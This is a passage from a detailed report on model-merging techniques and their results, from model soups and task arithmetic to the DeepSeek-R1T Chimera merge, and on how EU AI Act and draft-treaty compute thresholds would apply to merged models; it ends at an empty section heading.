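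Fine-tuned models share all of their pre-training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights lie in the same basin, a connected region of low error, while networks trained from random weights lie in different basins and make different mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, give a limit on what averaging two models can cost:

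error of the average − average error of the parents ≤ (L / 8) × distance²

Here L is the maximum curvature of the error, and the distance is measured between the parent models' weights. Halving that distance cuts the worst case to a quarter, and fine-tuning usually moves weights very little.

Models with a common ancestor do not always merge well. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from one ancestor can end up in a small number of separate basins. But useful merges nearly always need a common ancestor, so the European Commission's unsettled question of how to count a shared ancestor's compute applies to nearly all of them.

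### Model soups

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the versions' weights and called the result a model soup. They fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, 72 times on ImageNet, varying settings such as the size of the gradient steps and the length of training.

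A uniform soup averages all the versions. To make a greedy soup, the software ranks the versions by accuracy on images set aside from training. It starts with the best version, tries adding each of the others in turn, and keeps each one only if the average is at least as accurate on those images as before. It kept five of the 72 versions.

| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on five altered or harder image sets |
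|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| All 72 models run separately, outputs averaged | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The greedy soup did almost as well as running all 72 models, but used only as much compute as running one. The uniform soup did worse on ImageNet because it included versions trained with large gradient steps, some of which had left the shared basin. Wortsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a much larger image model, ViT-G, 58 times. A greedy soup of 14 versions reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a new record, compared with 90.72% for the version they would otherwise have chosen. Gains on text classification were smaller, mostly under one point.

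Under the optimization reading, making a greedy soup is a training run because it involves a search, while making a uniform soup is not. It is unclear whether to count the compute used to train the 44 rejected ViT-G versions, since none of their weights are in the final model. But the Commission counts the compute behind rejected samples of synthetic data. By the same reasoning, it should arguably count the rejected versions too, because the software could not have chosen the best 14 without them.

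### Adding and subtracting task vectors

A soup combines models that all learned the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined models that had learned different ones, using task vectors (fine-tuned weights minus original weights):

new weights = original weights + λ × task vector

The number λ controls the strength of the edit. Setting it to 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a negative value moves the weights in the opposite direction.

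Suppose a model has two weights, (1.0, 2.0). Task A depends only on the first weight, which should be 1.6, and task B only on the second, which should be 2.5. The error on each task is the squared distance from the right value. Fine-tuning on A gives (1.6, 2.1), and fine-tuning on B gives (0.9, 2.5), so the task vectors are (0.6, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.5).

| Model | Weights | Error on A | Error on B |
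|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Original + A | (1.6, 2.1) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Original + B | (0.9, 2.5) | 0.49 | 0 |
| Original + A + B | (1.5, 2.6) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average of the two fine-tuned models | (1.25, 2.3) | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Original − A | (0.4, 1.9) | 1.44 | 0.36 |

Adding the task vectors for A and B to the base model makes nearly the right change for both tasks. Averaging the two fine-tuned models is the same as adding half of each vector, so it makes only half of each change. Averaging eight models would make only an eighth of each change. Subtracting A's vector makes the model much worse at task A and slightly worse at task B.

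Ilharco and colleagues tested adding task vectors to CLIP on eight image tasks, including recognizing traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs. With two task vectors added, the model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. With all eight added, the best result was 91.2%.

To test subtraction, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic, and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. This reduced the original model's share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised its perplexity on ordinary text only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on harmless comments was less effective, leaving 1.8% of outputs toxic. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the direction of the vector mattered.

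The third operation is analogy. Suppose a developer wants a model to judge whether Yelp reviews are positive, but has labelled examples only for Amazon reviews. The developer can estimate the missing vector as

Yelp sentiment ≈ Amazon sentiment + (Yelp text − Amazon text)

where the last two vectors come from fine-tuning on unlabelled reviews. With the 2019 Google model T5-base, this scored 93.0% on Yelp. The model fine-tuned on Amazon labels alone scored 92.3%, and one fine-tuned on real Yelp labels scored 93.4%. The analogy therefore supplied more than half of the improvement that the missing labels would have brought, although the improvement was small to begin with.

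In all these experiments, Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing several values on held-out data, so under the optimization reading, even adding one vector can involve a small search. The capability reading counts only what a model gains, which makes subtraction a problem, because the edited GPT-2 behaved differently without gaining any new ability.

### Interference, TIES and DARE

Task vectors can interfere with one another. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identified two causes. Small, unimportant changes in some models can dilute a change that matters to another, and two models may change the same weight in opposite directions.

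Suppose the toy model is also fine-tuned on a task C, which depends on the first weight being 0.6, and this gives the vector (−0.4, 0.3). The average of the three vectors is (0.03, 0.3), so task A's important change to the first weight has almost disappeared. TIES ("trim, elect sign and merge") deals with this in three steps.

1. Trim. In each vector, keep only the largest changes and set the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues keep the top 20%, having found that a fine-tuned model performs about as well with only those. Keeping the larger of the two changes here gives (0.6, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−0.4, 0).
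2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. For the first weight, 0.6 outweighs −0.4, so the sign is positive. It is also positive for the second.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the nonzero changes that have the elected sign. This gives (0.6, 0.5).

Adding the result to the original weights gives (1.6, 2.5), which is exactly right for A and B. But the error on C rises from 0.16 to 1.00, because the vote went against C on the only weight that affects it.

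TIES usually beat simpler methods in Yadav and colleagues' tests. On a set of text tasks, merged T5-large models scored 59.6% with averaging, 73.3% with task arithmetic and 76.9% with TIES. A single model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1%, so merging still performed much worse than joint training.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE (drop and rescale), which reduces interference by randomly deleting each change in a vector with probability p and multiplying the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). If 1,000 changes each add 0.001 to a unit's output, the total is 1. Deleting 90% leaves about 100 changes, each now adding 0.01, so the total is still about 1, typically off by no more than 0.1. The developer can then merge the sparse vectors by any method, and they interfere less because they rarely change the same weights.

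Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights with little loss, and 99% in a 70-billion-parameter model. Their method, DARE, works when the effect of fine-tuning is spread over many tiny changes, usually within 0.002. It failed after continued pre-training, where changes reached about 0.03. An inspector who wants to repeat a DARE merge also needs the random seed, because DARE chooses which changes to delete at random and each seed gives different weights.

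How much a merged model seems to have gained can depend heavily on which parent it is compared with. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, cites a DARE merge of WizardLM, a model for following instructions, with WizardMath, which its developers had trained to solve mathematics problems. WizardLM scored 2.2 on school mathematics problems, and the merged model scored 66.3. Compared with WizardLM, it had gained a major ability without any gradient steps. But Yu and colleagues report that it was only about 3% better at these problems than WizardMath.

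### Weight disentanglement

TIES and DARE reduce interference without explaining why task vectors combine so well in the first place. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, stated the condition that has to hold, which they call weight disentanglement. Each task vector must change the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs:

- on task A's inputs, the model with every vector added gives the same outputs as the model with only A's vector
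- on inputs that belong to none of the tasks, it gives the same outputs as the original model

One experiment measured how much task vectors interfere with each other in CLIP by counting how often adding a second task's vector changed a prediction. Such changes were rare when the scaling factor λ was small and common when it was above 1. A randomly initialized network lacked this resistance to interference, so the resistance comes from pre-training.

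If fine-tuning moved the weights so little that the network's output changed in proportion to them, adding weight changes would just add up their effects. This simpler explanation does not fully account for the results. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced CLIP with its linear approximation and added the same eight vectors, average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. When they instead fine-tuned the linear version from the start, the vectors interfered less and the merged model reached 76.5%.

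Ilharco and colleagues noticed that the vectors for different tasks are usually nearly at right angles to each other, except when the tasks are similar, such as two kinds of digit recognition. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) traces the right angles and weight disentanglement to a common cause, and shows that encouraging right angles during fine-tuning makes the vectors combine better.

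If disentanglement were perfect, the merged model would behave exactly like one of the fine-tuned models on each task's inputs, so merging would add no new capabilities there. However, the definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks, so it doesn't cover problems that need the skills of two fine-tuned models at once, where a new capability would be most likely to appear.

### Which methods hold up on large models

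Most of this early evidence comes from image classifiers and small text models. Song and Zheng report that larger models seem to merge more easily, though nobody has a full theory of why. They also report that results get worse as developers merge more models with more varied tasks.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested six merging methods. For each of four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they took 12 public fine-tuned versions that nobody had designed to be merged, and ran the merged models on 16 benchmarks. On average, a single fine-tuned version scored 1.1 points below the original model. Merging all 12 with task arithmetic scored about one point above the original. TIES gained only 0.1 points, partly because Hitit and colleagues scaled its changes down to a tenth, which keeps the model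 close to the original. A newer method that reshapes the task vectors before combining them lost 2.4 points, and another that reshapes their sum lost 5.4.

The merged model also beat the best of its 12 parents for three of the four language models, by up to 1.7 points. These gains are small, and the tests measured general knowledge and reasoning rather than the skills each parent was fine-tuned for.

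Other recent results favour simple methods. *Souper-Model* (2025) found that plain averaging of carefully chosen models was more stable than TIES or DARE, which badly damaged the models' ability to use tools. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) merged groups of eight fine-tuned models with five methods. For T5-large, the average loss was 26.3 with plain averaging and 34.4 with task arithmetic, but results varied by about 25 around each average, so the gap is weak evidence that plain averaging is better.

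The merging methods that work best on large models are also the easiest to repeat, which makes merges easier for a regulator to check. The largest public merge, DeepSeek-R1T Chimera, has 671 billion parameters and combines closely related models.

### Merging inside a training run

Laboratories also merge models during pre-training by averaging checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during a run. Averaging helps because gradient steps tend to overshoot in one direction and then another. If the best value of a weight is 1.0 and five checkpoints have it at 1.3, 0.8, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.2, their average is 1.02, which is closer than any of the five.

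ByteDance tested checkpoint averaging on models with up to 200 billion parameters. Averaging raised the score on a programming test from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion parameters, and from 54.3 to 61.6 for a model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion for each token. The researchers usually averaged ten checkpoints, spaced further apart for larger models.

Averaging can replace a stage of training. Developers normally shrink the gradient steps towards the end of pre-training so that the weights settle. ByteDance split a run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained each branch on another 250 billion, shrinking the steps in one branch and keeping them constant in the other. Averages of checkpoints from the constant branch performed better than the other branch's model early on and about as well later. The researchers also used an average of earlier checkpoints to restart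 a run that had become unstable.

Checkpoint averaging is now common. ByteDance's paper notes that the technical reports for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 mention merging but give few details, and *Extra-Merge* (2026) treats equal averaging of checkpoints as the standard baseline. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose released base version is an average of its last six checkpoints, about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on the later ones. An inspector using Shavit's scheme could rerun every segment of that training without reproducing the released weights, unless the transcript also recorded the averaging.

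Some runs merge continuously. The software keeps a running average of the weights and updates it after every gradient step:

new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × current weights

The thesis *Model Merging* (2026) classifies this as a merge of successive checkpoints. Wortsman and colleagues' soup merged 14 ViT-G models that were each already a running average of this kind.

Developers also merge models during fine-tuning. *Command A* (2025) describes how the Canadian company Cohere built a language model with 111 billion parameters. Separate teams took one model that could already follow instructions and fine-tuned copies of it to specialize in areas such as code, mathematics, safety and long documents. Cohere averaged the specialists' weights, trained new specialists from the result using preferences between answers, and averaged those too. It then trained the merged model further, partly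 to repair flaws that merging had introduced. In some of these stages, the teams also averaged models from repeated runs that differed only in their random seed.

Cohere used plain weighted averages because more complex methods brought no significant improvement. Staff searched for good proportions by hand and by trying small variations, guided by 500 evaluation metrics. They found that merging took little compute and that evaluation was the bottleneck. A search that tested 500 candidates on 100 million tokens each would take about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, just over the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

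These merges all belong to runs that a developer would have to declare if the runs were large enough. A rule that exempted every merge would leave one step of each run out of the record, along with any search for the best proportions. It could also split a project like Cohere's into separate runs, so that no single declaration covered all the compute behind the finished model. Each specialist would be its own run, the merge that joined them would not count, and the final training would look like light fine-tuning of a model with no recorded origin. An exemption for people who average published models would therefore have to exclude merges that are steps in a developer's own training run.

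## DeepSeek-R1T Chimera: a 671-billion-parameter model made by merging

In late April 2025, the German software firm TNG Technology Consulting published DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera (R1T), a model with 671 billion parameters. TNG copied all of them from two open models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and V3-0324, and had no part in training either. R1 reasons at length before it answers, while V3-0324 usually answers directly and uses far fewer tokens. TNG wanted a model that reasoned about as well as R1 but more briefly. Its announcement, *Release of DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera* (2025), describes the result as "not a fine-tune or distillation".

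In July 2025 TNG released a successor, R1T2, which added a third parent, R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. VentureBeat reported that TNG built R1T2, like its predecessor, without further fine-tuning or retraining.

### Mixture of experts

All these models have the same mixture-of-experts architecture. Most of the layers each contain many small networks, called experts, along with a trained router that picks a few of them for each token. In an ordinary, "dense" language model, by contrast, every token passes through nearly all the weights.

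DeepSeek's design has 61 layers, of which 58 contain experts. Each of the 58 has a shared expert that processes every token and 256 routed experts. The router activates only eight of the routed experts for each token, so the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

The routed experts hold about 97% of the model's weights. By DeepSeek's published dimensions, each of the 14,848 routed experts has about 44 million weights, for a total of about 654 billion.

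### How TNG combined the weights

Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, describe the method. DeepSeek's files store the weights as 91,991 separate tables of numbers, called tensors. A program goes through them one at a time and computes

merged tensor = (1 − r) × V3-0324's tensor + r × R1's tensor

where r is R1's share, between 0 and 1. The researchers either merged every tensor or merged only the routed experts and left everything else, including the routers, as it was in V3-0324.

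They could also set a threshold, so that the program merged a tensor only if the two parents' versions differed enough. The measure is

difference = √(sum of squared differences between the weights / number of weights)

If the two four-weight models from earlier, (0.8, 0.1, 1.4, −0.3) and (0.6, 0.5, 1.2, 0.1), were tensors, their difference would be √(0.40 / 4), or about 0.32. The program would merge them if the threshold were 0.3 and keep the first if it were 0.4. TIES similarly trims small changes to individual weights, while TNG's method keeps or drops whole tensors.

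The model TNG released takes all its routed experts from R1 (r = 1) and everything else from V3-0324 (r = 0). TNG called this a "custom merge" of R1's experts in its announcement, but according to the paper the experts are plain copies, so making the model required no arithmetic on the weights.

R1 therefore supplies 97% of R1T's stored weights, but only about half of the weights that process each token (about 20 billion of 37 billion).

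This makes R1T an odd case for the any-change reading. The hash of the whole model matches neither parent, so the process would count as training under that reading. But DeepSeek had already published every weight in the model, with the same value in the same position. An inspector who hashed the tensors individually would find each one in one of the parents.

### What happened as R1's share increased

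Before choosing these settings, Klagges and colleagues made a series of models with different values of r, and all of them worked. They suggest that the parents lie in a shared valley of low error. One would expect this because V3-0324 and R1 both descend from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024.

The researchers scored each mixture on two tests and averaged the results. AIME-2024 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points of the AIME score. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and another language model grades the answers. These tests are narrow for a general-purpose model, since neither covers tool use, long documents or safety. The released model was also tested on BigCodeBench, a programming test.

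The average score mostly rose smoothly with R1's share, but the number of output tokens and the use of R1's reasoning format both rose steeply around an equal mixture. DeepSeek had trained R1 to write its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. Klagges and colleagues started every answer with the opening marker and recorded how often the model later wrote the closing one, which would show that it had moved on to its final answer. Mixtures usually wrote the closing marker when R1's share was 0.504 or more, and generally did not when it was smaller.

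A gradual change inside a model can produce a sudden change in its output. A language model selects each token according to probabilities, so a small shift can change which of two tokens it usually writes. The size of a change to the weights can therefore be a poor guide to its effect. Mixtures with shares of 0.50 and 0.51 differ by only 1% of the distance between the parents, but one usually finishes its reasoning in R1's format and the other does not.

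The released design came from the threshold experiments. The researchers started from an equal mixture and raised the threshold so that the program merged fewer and fewer tensors. The shared experts mostly dropped out of the merge first, then the attention tensors, which relate each token to earlier ones, until only the routed experts that differed most between the two models were left. Answers became steadily shorter, but scores held up until the program began to leave out many of R1's routed experts. Klagges and colleagues concluded that R1's reasoning ability depends mainly on those experts and that V3-0324's other parts could work with them.

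### Scores and later corrections

In TNG's original tests, R1T scored about as well as R1 with about 40% fewer output tokens. TNG later switched to benchmarks that were less favourable to R1T. In the Hugging Face model card for R1T's successor, *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, TNG acknowledges a larger gap between R1 and R1T than it had first published. TNG measured most of the Chimeras' scores itself and took most of the parent models' scores from published results.

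| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | R1T | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 (mathematics) | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 64.4 |

R1T matches R1 on science questions but scores almost 12 points lower on the 2025 mathematics problems. Calling it "R1-level" therefore overstates its performance, though it does clearly better than V3-0324 on all four tests.

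R1T2 does better, equaling or beating the original R1 on every test in the table. TNG says it is about 20% faster than R1 and more than twice as fast as R1-0528. All these models do the same amount of work per token, so R1T2 is faster because it writes shorter answers. It also fixes R1T's inconsistent use of the reasoning markers. TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) acknowledges that the model is not quite as capable as R1-0528.

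Other methods may shorten a model's reasoning better than merging does. Klagges and colleagues cite an experiment by Moonshot AI's Kimi team that found fine-tuning with a penalty for long answers produced more efficient models than merging. They also cite researchers who merged models at the 14- and 32-billion-parameter scales and had difficulty shortening answers without harming reasoning. The Chimeras avoided most of that harm at a much larger scale, but their parent models were unusually well matched.

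### How many people used it

Within a week of its release, R1T had processed more than a billion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. By late May 2025, it was processing close to 5 billion tokens a day on another platform, Chutes. R1T2 reached OpenRouter's 20 most popular models in August, according to TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Research*. In December, a study by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz listed TNG eighth among makers of open models.

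Download counts can miss this kind of use, because a hosting company can download the weights once and serve them to any number of people. By June 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's page for R1T, *DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera*, showed 66 downloads in a month. An exemption for models with few downloads could therefore cover a merged model that many people relied on through a host.

### The cost of the merge

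Averaging two models of this size takes about 1.3 × 10¹² operations. An ordinary computer could do that arithmetic in well under an hour. Reading and writing about 2 terabytes of files would probably take longer than the arithmetic.

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or roughly 2.5 trillion times as much as the merge. Even running the finished model takes vastly more computation than making it. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one day's use on Chutes in May 2025 came to about 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 300 million times the cost of an averaged merge.

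Testing the mixtures also takes far more computation than making them. Suppose a developer made 100 mixtures and had each one answer every AIME-2024 and MT-Bench question once, writing 10,000 tokens per answer. Generating the answers would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around 100,000 times as much as the 100 merges. The testing total is still only about 1/700 of the level at which the draft treaty on superintelligence would require a report.

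### Whether trying many mixtures is optimization

TNG's work looks like a search. Klagges and colleagues made many candidate models, scored them on benchmarks and used the scores to decide what to build. They describe the process as "searching the model space". Under a literal reading, the draft treaty would therefore count this as a training run.

But someone could have guessed the released settings. Copying one model's experts into the other is a natural thing to try, and a person who did so without running any benchmarks would have produced exactly the same weights. Under the optimization reading, only one of the two models would be the product of a training run, and nobody could tell which by inspecting the weights.

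A better guide is how much information the search passes into the weights. Choosing one of 100 mixtures conveys less than seven bits about the benchmark, which is hardly enough to teach a model anything. TNG's formula also allows a different proportion for each tensor, though Klagges and colleagues used a single one for simplicity. A search that picked one of ten values for each of 91,991 tensors could convey up to 38 kilobytes, and it would be much harder to argue that it was not optimization. The model card for R1T2 mentions "relatively fine-granular direct brain edits" but gives neither the proportions nor how TNG chose them.

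Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, providers do not have to count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. TNG's tests for R1T fit this exclusion well, because staff inferred from them that the routed experts mattered most and then designed a model around that idea. If a program had instead kept the highest-scoring mixture, the scores would have determined the weights directly, and the exclusion should not apply.

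### Counting DeepSeek-V3 once or three times

The same guidelines count the compute used to train a merged model's parents towards its cumulative compute, and this should apply to copied experts as well as averaged weights. R1T2's total depends heavily on how the compute of a shared ancestor is counted, which is unsettled.

The totals below are rough calculations, not figures from TNG or the Commission. They cover only pre-training and use the estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.

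| Model | Parents | V3 counted once | V3 counted for each parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1T | V3-0324, R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| R1T2 | V3-0324, R1, R1-0528 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |

If V3's training compute is counted three times, R1T2's total is only about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP short of the Act's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, before any post-training is included. Scher and colleagues' estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 suggests that R1's post-training alone used more than that shortfall. R1T2 would then be over the threshold, and its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and would lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models. The provider could argue in the notification that R1T2 is less capable than the most advanced models, but the duties for systemic-risk models would apply unless the Commission agreed.

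Counting V3's pre-training three times would have absurd results. R1T2 would be presumed to pose systemic risk, while its parent R1-0528, which beats it on every test in the table of scores, would stay well below the threshold because it came from only one pre-training run. By the same method, a developer who averaged the last six checkpoints of a single run would have to count nearly the whole run six times.

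Using V3's total parameter count would also give the wrong number. With all 671 billion parameters, the usual formula puts V3 alone at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold. The Commission's annex does define the parameters in that formula as the model's total, but it offers the formula only for some dense models. Its more general method counts the operations the model performs, which for a mixture of experts like V3 means using the active parameters.

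A higher threshold would resolve the question for R1T2 but not for merges of larger models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### What TNG told users in the EU

TNG, a German company, evidently found the rules hard to apply to its own free models. On the Hugging Face card for R1T2, it recommends that every user in the EU either study the AI Act's requirements and assess their own compliance, or stop using the Chimeras there after 1 August 2025. TNG released R1T2 on 2 July, before the European Commission published its guidelines on 18 July.

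The advice was probably too cautious. The duties that began on 2 August 2025 apply to providers of general-purpose models, not to people who merely use them. Both Chimeras were also on the EU market early enough to qualify for the European Commission's later deadline of August 2027. A company that builds the model into a product may have separate duties for that product, so the warning was more relevant to such companies than to ordinary users.

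It is less clear whether TNG itself is a provider. Under the Commission's one-third criterion, the limit for modifying V3-0324 is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and TNG's copying used almost no compute. If R1's training counts as part of the modification, the answer again depends on whether the pre-training of V3, the shared ancestor, is included. If it is, R1's training exceeds the limit several times over. If it isn't, only R1's post-training counts, which Scher and colleagues' estimate would put at around 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the limit.

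Even if TNG were a provider, it would only have to document its modification, which used no training data. The open-source exemptions would probably also remove most of the paperwork, because the weights of R1T2 are free under the permissive MIT licence.

The Commission's underlying test is whether a model has changed significantly from the original, which assumes that there is only one original. TNG's method treats V3-0324 as the base, and R1T scored 15 points higher than V3-0324 on AIME-2024. But 97% of R1T's weights come from R1, and it differs from R1 mainly in giving shorter and slightly less accurate answers. Whether a regulator finds a significant change in capability could therefore depend on which parent it treats as the original.

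## Whether merging can create a capability neither parent has

DeepSeek-R1T Chimera mostly scored between its two parents, so tests of the parents would have given a regulator a good idea of what it could do. Other merges may be less predictable. People who say that merging creates new capabilities can mean three different things:

- The merged model has both parents' skills and uses each on its own kind of task.
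- It can do tasks that need both skills at once, which neither parent does well.
- It has an ability that otherwise appears only when one model trains on all the parents' data.

Testing the parent models is enough unless merging can combine their skills into a new capability, in which case the merged model needs its own tests. If merging can match joint training, developers could replace one large training run with several small ones, which would make limits on the size of runs much less effective.

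### Keeping both parents' skills

Merged models usually keep most of what their parents learned. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested this in a large experiment, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, using Google's PaLM-2 language models with up to 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each model on eight kinds of task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis, then merged these "experts" and compared the merged model with a single model trained on all eight. They also tested both on four kinds of task that none of these models had trained on, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

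The table shows their results for eight experts merged with task arithmetic. A score of 1 means that the merged model does as well on a trained task as the expert for that task, or as well on a new task as the original model.

| Original model | Trained tasks, merged | Trained tasks, joint training | New tasks, merged | New tasks, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
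| 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 24 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 64 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 64 billion, pre-trained only | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.35 | 1.72 |

Merging always did worse than joint training on the tasks used in training, though the gap was small for large instruction-tuned models. On new tasks, the largest instruction-tuned merged model beat joint training. Yadav and colleagues suggest that combining many experts averages out noise in their weights.

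That result is good evidence that merging can improve a model's general performance, but weak evidence that it can create a new capability. A score of 1.09 means a 9% improvement on tasks that the original model could already do. The baseline is also the original model, and one of the experts might have improved on it just as much.

A skill can also move to a model that never trained for it. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, took two public versions of a Qwen2.5 model that had trained on the same school mathematics problems. One had learned from worked answers, and the other had gone on to reinforcement learning. They computed

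reasoning vector = weights after reinforcement learning − weights after worked answers

and added it to the official instruction-following version of Qwen2.5. With 1.5 billion parameters, this model's score on school mathematics rose from 45.1% to 47.7%. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues also report a larger gain, to 50.0%, but for that test they added "think step by step" to the prompt, which they had not done for the original model.

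Most of the improvement came from an ability that the donor, the model trained with reinforcement learning, already had. The donor scored 46.8% on the mathematics problems. On BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, adding the vector raised the original model's score from 6.7% to 16.9%, close to the donor's 16.7%. On a programming test, the merged model scored 57.1%, beating the original's 54.9% and the donor's 51.8%. But the test has only 164 problems, so the merged model's lead over the original was about four problems in a single run.

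### Tasks that need both skills

A merged model can be much better than both its parents at a task without beating the better parent at any single step. Suppose a task has two steps. One parent gets the first step right 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and the other parent's rates are reversed. If the steps are independent, each parent completes the whole task 18% of the time. A merged model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it 64% of the time. Someone who tested only the parents on the whole task would badly underestimate the merged model.

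Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) found an effect of this kind in *LoRA Soups*. They took Llama-7b, an early open model from Meta, and trained one adapter for it on mathematics problems and another on general programming. They tested the models on 1,319 word problems with numbers too large for a model to handle reliably on its own. Each model had to work out the mathematics and write a short program to calculate the answer.

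| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.91% |
| Programming adapter | 8.04% |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.18% |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Merged adapters | 21.11% |

Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model must have solved problems that neither parent could. The programming adapter's score was about 2 percentage points higher than the original model's, and the mathematics adapter's was about 8 points higher, so together they solved at most 16.3% of the problems. The merged model solved 21.1%, which leaves nearly 5%, or about 63 problems, that only the merged model solved.

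This argument depends on each adapter still being able to solve everything the original model could. Otherwise, the two parents could have solved up to 22.2% of the problems between them. For that to explain the merged model's score, the merged model would have had to solve nearly every problem that either parent solved, and the parents could have had no more than about 15 problems in common. Such a small overlap is unlikely because the programming adapter solved 106 problems, so the conclusion is probably right, though the totals alone don't prove it.

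The comparison with joint training is less clear. The jointly trained adapter sometimes failed to write a program at all, while the merged models produced one in more than 99% of cases. Part of the merged models' lead may therefore come from following the required format more reliably.

The merge also involved some training. Prabhakar and colleagues gave each adapter its own proportion in each layer and found good proportions by taking gradient steps on a small sample of the two datasets. Fixed equal proportions did worse. Under the optimization reading, this merge was a training run, although it adjusted very few numbers and used no examples of the combined task.

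Two skills may be close to the practical limit for this method. In a separate experiment, Prabhakar and colleagues trained adapters on differently formatted versions of the same task to test whether a merge could handle unseen formats. With three adapters, every merging method did worse than joint training. The other well-known case, a merge of Japanese and mathematics models that solves word problems in Japanese, also combines two skills.

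### An ability that appeared only with joint training

The mathematics and programming task divides neatly into parts that the parents have learned. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied an ability that does not divide this way. They call a capability emergent if fine-tuning produces it without targeting it.

Their experiment uses activation oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues developed for auditing other models (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

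One test is based on the game Taboo. Researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle then looks at the model's activations and tries to name the word. The oracle never trains on this game or on activations from fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more varied training data usually improved an oracle's results on this and other auditing tests. The ability could therefore depend on learning several tasks together.

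Zhou and Rodolà merged two oracles, each trained on a different task. One had learned to classify activations, for example by judging whether the text that produced them was positive. The other had learned to answer questions about the instructions a model had received. They compared the results with an oracle trained on both tasks.

Neither parent found the secret word more than 9.5% of the time. The merges found it between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time, so the best merge was slightly better than either parent. It was still only about half as good as the jointly trained oracle, which found the word 23.7% of the time. At classification, which one parent had learned directly, the same merge kept 84% of the jointly trained oracle's performance after a correction for guessing.

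### Why no mixture reached the joint model

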